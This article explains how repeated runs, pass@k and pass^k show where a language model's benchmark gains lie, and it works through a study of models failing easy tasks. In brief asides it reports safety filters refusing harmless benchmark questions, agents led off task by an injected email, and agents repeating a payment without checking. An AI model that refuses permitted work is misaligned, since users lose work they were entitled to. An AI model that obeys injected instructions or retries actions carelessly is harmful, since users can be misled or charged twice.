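# Telling Gains in a Language Model's Worst Performance from Gains in Its Best

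## What an average benchmark score leaves out

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and generates text in reply. People who build, buy or regulate these models compare them mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each consisting of a question or task and a way of scoring the answer. A run is one independent attempt by a model at an item. Usually the model gets one run at each item, each run is marked right or wrong, and the score is the percentage marked right.

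The scoring method depends on the task. SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 real issues from public software projects. The model changes the code to fix each issue, and automated tests check whether the change works. For short written answers, a second model often does the marking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without search or code tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy, and used another model to check each final answer against a reference. It ran every question six times. Most papers on AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) report only one run per task, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out.

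One run would be enough if a model always did the same thing with the same item. It doesn't.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software called a decoder then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (64%), escalate the case (20%), ask a clarifying question (14%) or deny the request (2%). Given the same complaint each time, this agent escalates in one run out of five on average.

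Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a high one spreads it out. In the same toy example, the order lookup gets 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at 2. At temperature zero, the decoder skips the draw and always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token affects the choice of the next, so one early difference can grow into a different answer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and go on to use different strategies.

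A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make every run identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The variation came from how the server adds numbers. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, affects the order of the additions. When the top two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks.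 After the company's engineers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Hardware has a similar effect, and it can change the benchmark score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The variation vanished with more precise arithmetic. The two models that do not write out long working varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but it matters a good deal for those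 between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token was already uncertain.

Agents' scores vary even more between runs, because webpages change, databases update and tools time out. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified in twelve configurations, ten times each. The best and worst scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the gap.

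### The success probability of an item

The outcome of a run is partly a matter of chance, and the odds differ from item to item. The success probability, p, is the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly on a single run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. Repeating the run can change the outcome but doesn't change p. Its value depends on the model, settings, tools and scoring method as well as the item, so another model may have a much higher p on the same item.

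The settings can change which model scores higher. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested included DeepSWE-preview, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. In one set of agent software, with each model at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks and the original solved 23.9%. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% and the original 22.3%. This reversal illustrates why Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the model version, the date and the temperature with every result.

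What a benchmark score estimates is the mean of p over the items:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, models each observed result as the item's own mean plus random noise, which tends to cancel out over many items. Miller recommends running each item several times to make the average more precise. If the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run per item cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and no number of extra runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated results are also needed to see how the success probabilities vary, but an analyst who collects them on this advice may publish only their mean.

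Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise, because doing so can change p itself. Suppose a model answers true/false questions in one token, again with p spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so every p above a half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. The average stays at 50%, but every flaky item (right on some runs, wrong on others) is now either always right or always wrong. Real answers run to many tokens and the rounding is never this clean, but someone who tests only at temperature zero may still see a more consistent model than its users will.

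### Three models that score 90%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and three models all average 90% on it.

| Model | Success probability | Average score | Run-to-run standard deviation of the score | Misses in a second run that repeat a miss from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 90 items, 0 on 10 | 90% | 0 points | 10 of 10 |
| B | 0.9 on all 100 | 90% | 3 points | about 1 of 10 |
| C | 1 on 80 items, 0.5 on 20 | 90% | 2.2 points | about 5 of 10 |

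One run isn't enough to tell the three models apart, even with the full list of right and wrong answers, because each model gets about 90 right and ten wrong. A second run shows the difference. Model A misses the same ten items again. Model B also misses about ten, but it got nearly all of them right the first time.

Two models that both average 90% on a benchmark are equally useful for a stream of unrelated one-off jobs. If every job is a fresh draw from the kind of item in the benchmark, each model has a 90% chance of getting a given job right and a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of completing ten jobs without a mistake. How each model's successes are spread across items matters when the user can return to the same item or choose which items to give the model.

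A programmer with a good set of automated tests is better off with B. The programmer can rerun B whenever it fails the tests, and it will eventually solve every item, in an average of 1.1 attempts each. Model A will fail the same ten items no matter how many times it is run. B also benefits from voting. If the user runs the model three times and accepts only an answer that at least two runs share, B's expected score rises from 90% to 97%, while A and C stay at 90%.

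A firm that wants one particular task done ten thousand times unsupervised should choose model A, provided the task is among the 90 items that A reliably gets right, which a trial run or two will show. Model B would fail about a thousand times. Model C is as dependable as A on 80 items. It can also solve the other 20 if something can check its work, but without a check it gets them right only about half the time.

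*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also criticises accuracy figures because they give the same score to an agent that always fails the same few tasks and to one that fails just as often but at random. The paper draws its standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. By that standard A is better than B, but only for a user who knows which ten items A cannot do, since even a repeatable failure can surprise someone who has not seen it before.

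Real models are mixtures of these three, and the differences between them are large enough to matter. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twenty models, varying the wording of each question instead of repeating it unchanged as a repeated-run study would. It examined 118 pairs of models whose average scores were within 2 points of each other. In about half the pairs, one model scored higher when only one of five wordings had to be answered correctly, and the other scored higher when all five did. Many of these reversals were slight, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from Meta, on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their averages differed by no more than 0.1 points, but Llama 3 led by 10.0 points when all five answers had to be correct and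 trailed by 9.3 when only one did.

Repeated runs on unchanged questions can vary just as widely. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions built around a geochemistry simulator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 59% of the questions correctly on some of its four runs and incorrectly on others, while its total score had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The true share of inconsistent questions is probably higher, since a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right on all four runs about two thirds of the time.

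### What developers change

Developers have several ways to raise an average, and each could act on p differently.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Post-training is the training that follows, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program grades each attempt against a known solution or a set of tests. Training then makes the token choices in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, so training gets the most signal from problems the model already solves some of the time.

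Reasoning effort is a setting for how much working a model does before it answers, and it changes results without any new training. Anthropic describes the effort setting for its Claude models as a control on how many tokens Claude uses on a request. The levels in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* range from "low", which skips the working on simple tasks, to "max", which puts no limit on its depth. Raising the effort doesn't necessarily let a model solve harder problems. When Kelly and colleagues raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its chance of answering four related questions correctly on all sixteen runs, four per question, rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its chance of at least one success among those runs was close to 100% throughout.

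A token budget is a cap on how many tokens a model may generate, usually for one run. A run that hits the cap before reaching an answer counts as a failure, even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues saw this in 2.0% of the runs of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model with very long working. The length of the working varies between runs, so the same item can fit under the cap in one run and exceed it in another. A larger budget can therefore raise p on items the model could already solve.

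### The question behind a higher score

The 10.5-point gap between DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B at their recommended temperatures amounts to about 52 more successes per run on 500 tasks. That gain could come from 52 tasks going from p = 0 to p = 1, or from p rising by 0.21 on 250 tasks that Qwen3-32B could already solve occasionally. The two averages are also consistent with large gains on some tasks outweighing losses on others. Such losses do occur. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models for the multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, but success became more frequent on 25% of the questions and less frequent on 32%.

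A model's probability of success varies across a benchmark's items, from 0 on some to 1 on others, with the rest in between. A rise in the average score does not show which part of this distribution has moved.

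## What "floor" and "ceiling" mean, and how they are computed

An evaluator who wants to know which items improved has to run each one several times and report more than the mean. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs on an item is correct, averaged over the items. Another, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k runs are correct, averaged the same way. Researchers use pass@k to measure a model's ceiling, meaning what it can solve at least once in k runs, and pass^k to measure its floor, meaning what it solves every time. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary average score.

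### Where the measures come from

Pass@k suits programming, where a user can test each attempt and keep one that works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and credited the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 automated tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed.

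Codex-S, a version with further training, wrote at least one working program in 100 runs for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average token log-probability for each problem, without running the tests, 44.5% of their choices worked.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service tasks, where a second attempt may come too late. A model acts as an agent for a shop or an airline, following written policies and changing orders or bookings in a database, while a second model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the information they asked for. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed, was below 25%.

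### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

If runs are independent, an item with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k and a pass^k of p^k. Evaluators estimate both by running the item n times, with n at least as large as k, and counting the correct runs, c. The estimates for that item are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model gets an item right on five of six runs, and k is 4. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Averaging each estimate over all the items gives the benchmark's pass^4 and pass@4.

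Chen and colleagues show that skipping the counting and using c/n in place of p underestimates pass@k. By the same reasoning, it overestimates pass^k. An item with p = 0.9 has a true pass^4 of 65.6%, but the shortcut gives 72.3% on average when n is 6. The error shrinks as n grows, so of two identical models, the one with fewer runs would look more dependable.

Both measures should also come from the same runs. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. A developer who reports each measure at its own best temperature describes two different sets of success probabilities.

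### The two measures for models A, B and C

The three models from the previous section all average 90%, and pass@4 and pass^4 tell them apart.

| Model | Success probability | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass@k for very large k | pass^k for very large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 90 items, 0 on 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 0.9 on all 100 | 99.99% | 65.6% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 1 on 80 items, 0.5 on 20 | 98.75% | 81.25% | 100% | 80% |

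Models A and B are the two extremes. Any model with a 90% average has a pass^4 between B's 65.6% and A's 90%, and a pass@4 between A's 90% and B's 99.99%. For a given average, more variation in p between items raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

That is why raising the average score to the power k gives the wrong pass^k. For GPT-4o on the τ-bench retail tasks, this method would give a pass^8 of 2%, but the measured value was not far below 25%. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 81.6% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with a pass^4 of 56.1%. If the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been 44%. Both models were much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

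As k grows, pass@k tends to the share of items with p above 0, and pass^k to the share with p equal to 1. Real tests use far too few runs to reach these limits. Chen and colleagues describe a problem that Codex solves with probability 0.005. The pass@100 for that problem is only 39%, although the limit is 100%. An item with p = 0.999 has a pass^4 of 99.6%, so four runs will rarely distinguish it from an item the model never fails.

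The gap between pass@k and pass^k is zero only if the model always passes or always fails each item. Bjarnason and colleagues take a low pass^k relative to pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration, and Rabanser and colleagues read the divergence as a gap between capability and reliability. The size of the gap gives some indication of how many items the model passes on some runs and fails on others. But the gap widens with k for any model that has such items, because extra runs can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. *LOGIGEN* describes the two curves as moving in starkly contrasting directions, but those directions follow from how the metrics are defined, so only the distance between the curves is a finding.

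### How rare a success still counts as ability?

"Every item with p above 0" is an odd definition of what a model can do, because random guessing can satisfy it. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model on probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. The model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 runs per problem. Picking one of the 30 answers at random each time would give a pass@k of 98.7% after 128 runs.

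Researchers use pass@k at large k in a dispute about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats this score as the limit of a model's reasoning ability, and reports that models without reinforcement learning overtake models trained with it at large k. Whether this reflects a difference in ability depends partly on how many of the successes that come only after many attempts are luck.

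On some tests, a few runs can decide whether a question counts as solved. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 1,024 runs per question on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Of the 30 questions from 2024, a Qwen model solved 27 at least once, and reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced that to 25. The original model had solved one of the two lost questions only three times and the other only once. Random guessing would produce about one success in 1,024 runs. Even if the original model had a 1-in-1,024 chance of solving the second question on each run, 37% of repeat tests with 1,024 runs would produce no correct answer. The original model never solved one of the 2025 questions, which the trained model solved 24 times. Random guessing can't explain that, but a faulty shortcut that happens to reach the right number could.

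Counting a run as correct only if both the working and the answer are right removes lucky guesses, but it doesn't solve the problem of small samples. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) made this stricter comparison on 50 hard problems with 192 runs each, and found differences of 2 to 10 points that could have been due to chance. Luck also matters less on tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

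Dragoi and colleagues propose replacing "at least once" with an explicit success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of items with p of at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights that depend on k. The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for pass@4 but about 0.001 for pass@1024. For pass^k, it is k/(k + 1), or 0.8 for pass^4. So pass@4 roughly measures the share of items a model solves at least one time in five, and pass^4 the share it solves at least four times in five. Pass@1024 mostly depends on how many items the model solves at least about once in a thousand attempts.

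Training results also suggest that early successes are better evidence of ability than late ones. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) trained a model on its own correct responses to multiple-choice problems that it had failed on one run but solved in at least one of eight more. The benefit came from problems solved within the first few extra runs, while those that took longer added no net gain. With four options, a random guesser has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight runs, so many of the late successes may have been guesses.

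Pass@k at a small k is a reasonable estimate of a model's ceiling if the answers are hard to guess. When k is in the hundreds or thousands, it is also necessary to check the model's working or require a minimum success rate. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that fails a problem in every one of a limited number of runs may still have some chance of solving it.

### When a uniform gain looks like a gain in the floor

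Pass@k and pass^k measure the top and bottom of a model's performance, but both are functions of the same p, so they are not independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calls them projections of one distribution. An equal improvement on every item can therefore look like a gain in the floor or in the ceiling, depending on how hard the test is.

Suppose a new version of a model raises p from 0.90 to 0.95 on every item of an easy test. Pass^4 rises from 65.6% to 81.5%, while pass@4 stays within 0.01 percentage points of 100%. On a hard test, suppose p rises from 0.10 to 0.20 on every item. Pass@4 rises from 34% to 59%, while pass^4 stays below 0.2%. The odds of success roughly doubled on every item in both cases, but someone reporting the results would say the model had become more reliable on the easy test and more capable on the hard one.

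A claim that the floor rose needs a comparison with what a uniform gain would have produced. Take an older model with p = 0.9 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 70%. Here are four ways for a newer model to reach 75%:

| Change | Success probabilities | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.90 and 0.50 | 96.9% | 35.9% |
| Same number of points added to every item | 0.95 and 0.55 | 97.9% | 45.3% |
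| Odds multiplied by the same factor on every item | 0.92 and 0.58 | 98.4% | 42.0% |
| Gain only on the stronger half | 1.00 and 0.50 | 96.9% | 53.1% |
| Gain only on the weaker half | 0.90 and 0.60 | 98.7% | 39.3% |

Pass^4 rises in all four cases, even when the model improves only on the items it found harder. A pass^4 of 53.1% is evidence that the gain was concentrated on items the model could nearly always do, because it is well above what either kind of uniform gain would give. A pass^4 of 44% would be ambiguous, because it is above the prediction for equal odds but not the one for equal points, so the evaluator has to state which kind of uniform gain is the comparison. Equal odds is usually the better choice, because an item at 0.98 has no room for five more points.

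Kelly and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort mainly raises the floor. On their questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 (the ceiling) of 97.9% at both the lowest and the highest effort tested, while its pass^4 (the floor) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. But the ceiling had only 2.1 points left to gain, and almost any improvement would have raised the floor on a test this easy.

The same problem arises when performance falls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tool calls fail at random, at rates of up to 60%. Pass@3 hardly changed while pass^3 dropped sharply, and the paper concludes that errors damage consistency much more than peak capability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models tested, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points, and pass^3 ended at 56.5%. A small uniform loss would be enough to widen the gap this much. If the model had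 the same success probability on 77% of the tasks and always failed the rest, lowering that probability from about 0.955 to 0.90 would widen the gap by the same amount and leave pass@3 at 77%.

Sometimes the comparison does rule out an even change. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents on office and household tasks with added hazards, such as an email in which someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% to 29.5% with the hazards present. If every task had p = 0.295, the model would have solved 75% of them at least once in four runs and fewer than 1% all four times. It solved 44% at least once and about 17% all four times. The hazards made many tasks impossible or nearly impossible for the model and barely affected others.

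### Four meanings of "worst case"

Papers on reliability use "floor" and "worst case" for at least four different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

When the prompt stays the same, pass^k measures failure across repeated runs. Failure across rewordings is different, because a model may answer one version of a prompt correctly every time and another never. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore scores the two separately, and also scores how well agents cope with faulty tools. τ-bench mixes the two. It runs the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between runs comes from how the customer words the request.

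In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by giving 13 models several paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, without randomly sampling tokens. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and a model's answers conflicted in up to 47% of the paraphrase sets. The paper counts the questions answered correctly in at least one wording, the counterpart of pass@k, and those answered correctly in all of them, the counterpart of pass^k. Some of the changes may have other causes, because human reviewers judged that 2% to 8% of the paraphrase pairs did not ask exactly the same thing, and rounding can change an answer even at temperature zero.

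Failure on easy items is about which items a model gets wrong. Model A is perfectly consistent, but if most people find the ten items it always fails trivial, a user will rightly think it unreliable. "Easy" must therefore be defined independently of the model being tested. Kelly and colleagues define it by human performance, keeping only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question.

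The most harmful failures may be infrequent, and a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure harm. Lia and Roy Dipta therefore recorded the kind of failure as well as whether the task succeeded. In one of their tests, an app returned an error that didn't show whether the agent's action, such as a payment, had gone through. Agents mishandled this in about half of the runs, most often by repeating the action without checking. In 41% of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice, and in 51% the app refused the repeat. The same careless retry may or may not charge the user twice, depending on the app. Milletarì and Kundu likewise say that success rates support an assessment of how severe failures are but cannot replace it.

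All four differ from the true minimum, which is a model's lowest success probability over every input it could receive. No finite test can measure that. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities, but it doesn't cover tasks outside the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu point out that even perfect knowledge of p on every benchmark task leaves uncertainty about untested tasks, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Even on the tested tasks, rare failures are easy to miss without a very large number of runs.

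Pass^k and the minimum can rank models in opposite orders, even within a single benchmark. Model A has a pass^4 of 90% and model B has 65.6%, but A's lowest success probability on any item is 0, while B's is 0.9.

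## How often leading models fail easy tasks

Most benchmarks consist mainly of hard items, so they give little information about how often models fail easy ones. Kelly and colleagues at Google released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to measure this directly. In one item, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The test repeats every item and includes close variants of it, so it combines three of the four meanings of "worst case": failure across runs, across versions of a task, and on easy items.

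### How the team built the test

The team started from social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. It assembled 500 trial questions, sorted them into 23 narrow skills such as counting objects or reading a chart, and wrote new items, called seeds, that each needed only one skill. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. Five models also tried each seed four times, and at least one attempt had to fail. The team ended up with 321 seeds.

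For each seed, the team wrote four variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and may change the correct answer. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure, this time in four runs by each of seven models. This produced 315 complete prompt families of one seed and four variants.

Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without a calculator, web search or AI. They answered 80.3% correctly, and the median time was a minute and a half. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 for ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or variants that changed the task. Finally, the team cut one variant from each surviving family, leaving 136 families of four, or 544 items, of which 316 include an image.

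The audit rejected nearly half of the families that people had found easy, so it may well have missed a few wrong answer keys. Another model reviewed the failures and judged that 3% of the answers marked wrong might be correct.

People also make mistakes on these items. On the 136 surviving seeds, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, and the team attributed every miss to a human slip. Twelve of the 18 models averaged higher than that on the full test. The comparison is rough, because each person tried a seed only once and never saw the variants. Nobody knows how often a person would get all four items in a family right four times each.

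Human performance is a poor guide to which items a model will find easy. Across 19 of the skills, human accuracy and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the skills where people did better. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was the skill people did worst on. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, and people found both easy. Even within the final set, models averaged 89% on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that only three had solved.

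### How the scoring works

Each model ran each item six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated pass@4 and pass^4 for every item in the usual way. They then combined the four items in each family. If a₁ to a₄ are the items' pass@k values and b₁ to b₄ their pass^k values, then:

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^k = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

The paper's main measure, the Family Reliability Gap, is the chance that at least one run in a family is correct minus the chance that all of them are, averaged over families. With k = 4, each family has 16 runs, four on each item.

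A single failure can sharply lower family pass^4. Suppose a model gets three of a family's four items right on all six runs and the fourth on five of six. That one failure in 24 runs lowers the fourth item's pass^4, and therefore the family's, to 33%. If the model fails the fourth item every time, family pass^4 is 0%. Family pass@4 is 100% in both cases.

### The results

These are the scores for nine of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

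| Model | Average score | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
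| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The models in the first five rows are also the top five overall. They score 96% to 98% on a single run, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. Small differences in the average score become large ones when 16 runs in a row must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on average score and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of the difference comes from safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's runs on these harmless questions. Without those refusals, its family pass^4 would have been 67.4%.

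Of the 5,823 failed runs across all 18 models, 95% were wrong answers. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or a miscount (23%). The model Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes by reading one failed response for each item that a model got wrong, and the team only spot-checked its labels. A second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the items include images. But the top nine models also do worse on the image families, with a family pass^4 of 64% to 89%, compared with 83% to 97% on text-only families.

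In 40% of the cases where a model failed an item, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed key condition. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 questions that exploit this sort of habit, including whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot.

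In 42 of the 132 cases where a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, it worked out the right result and then wrote down a different final answer. These are the clearest lapses, because the model plainly had the skill, and they came mostly from the smallest models.

### What the family gap mixes together

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability. Their evidence is that family pass@4 is close to 100% for every leading model. But that requires only one success in 16 runs spread over four different items. A model could fail three of the four items every time and still have a family pass@4 of 100%. Luck can also help, since 16 random guesses at a count between one and ten would include the right number 81% of the time.

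The Family Reliability Gap therefore includes both consistent failures, which are items that a model got wrong on all six runs, and flaky items. On average across the models, each accounts for about half of the shortfall in family pass^4.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, has a family gap of 7.6 points, but its gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on individual items is only 0.4 points. With four items in a family, inconsistency between runs can account for at most about 1.6 of the 7.6 points. The model gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs, and its scores suggest that about 66 of them came from about 11 items that it failed on every run. It is very close to model A, which always fails the same items. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a gap of 31 points on individual items, so much of its failure comes from inconsistency between runs.

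A model that solves three of four nearly identical tasks could be said to have the skill, and missing the fourth could be called a failure of reliability even if it happens every time. That is a sensible use of "reliability", and the difference between failing an item sometimes and failing it always may not matter to a user who can't predict which version will fail. It does matter for working out what a new release has improved, because a developer might fix occasional failures by making the model more careful, while an item the model always fails may need better vision.

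### Failures follow the item more than the skill

If a model lacked a skill altogether, it would tend to fail all four items in a family. Kelly and colleagues tested for this by calculating what family pass^4 would be if failures on the four items were unrelated. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8% on individual items, so its family pass^4 would be 0.938^4, or 77.4%, if failures were unrelated, and 93.8% if they always came in whole families. The observed figure was 80.5%, so failing one item only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Across the top 12 models, the observed figure was only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the prediction for unrelated failures. Of the families in which one of these models failed any item, 61% to 85% had failures on just one.

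Different models tend to fail the same items, which suggests that the failures are not random lapses. In families where at least three models failed, the worst item received 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random item in the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same item, which had 78 failed runs out of 108. The other three items together had 11 failed runs out of 324.

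Random lapses would not fall on the same variant across models from three companies. Either something about that variant is hard for current models, or its reference answer has a flaw that the audit missed. In both cases, models fail it as they would a hard item, even though it looks to a person much like the other variants.

### What changed between two releases

Scores on individual items are useful for comparing successive versions of a model. Family scores are less useful because family pass@4 is already 100%. Each ± figure is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

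| Model | Average score | pass@4 | pass^4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% ± 1.4 | 94.9% ± 2.0 | 3.1 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% ± 1.5 | 97.5% ± 1.6 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% ± 2.7 | 80.7% ± 3.8 | 9.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% ± 1.9 | 91.5% ± 2.6 | 3.8 points |

OpenAI's update seems to have improved only the model's worst performance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved no more of the items than GPT-6 Astra when counting any item solved at least once, but it nearly stopped failing the ones it could solve. Anthropic's update improved both worst and best performance. The share of items failed in all four runs fell from 10.1% to 4.7%, and the difference between pass@4 and pass^4 also fell by more than half. Fewer refusals explain a little of this, since Fable 5.1 refused 1.9% of runs and Fable 5.2 refused 0.6%.

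The evidence for Anthropic's gains is much stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's. Between the two Fable versions, pass^4 rose by 10.8 points, give or take 4.6, and pass@4 rose by 5.4, give or take 3.3. Between the two Astra versions, pass^4 rose by 2.6 points, give or take 2.6, which is on the border of what chance could produce. These margins assume that the results for each pair of models are independent.

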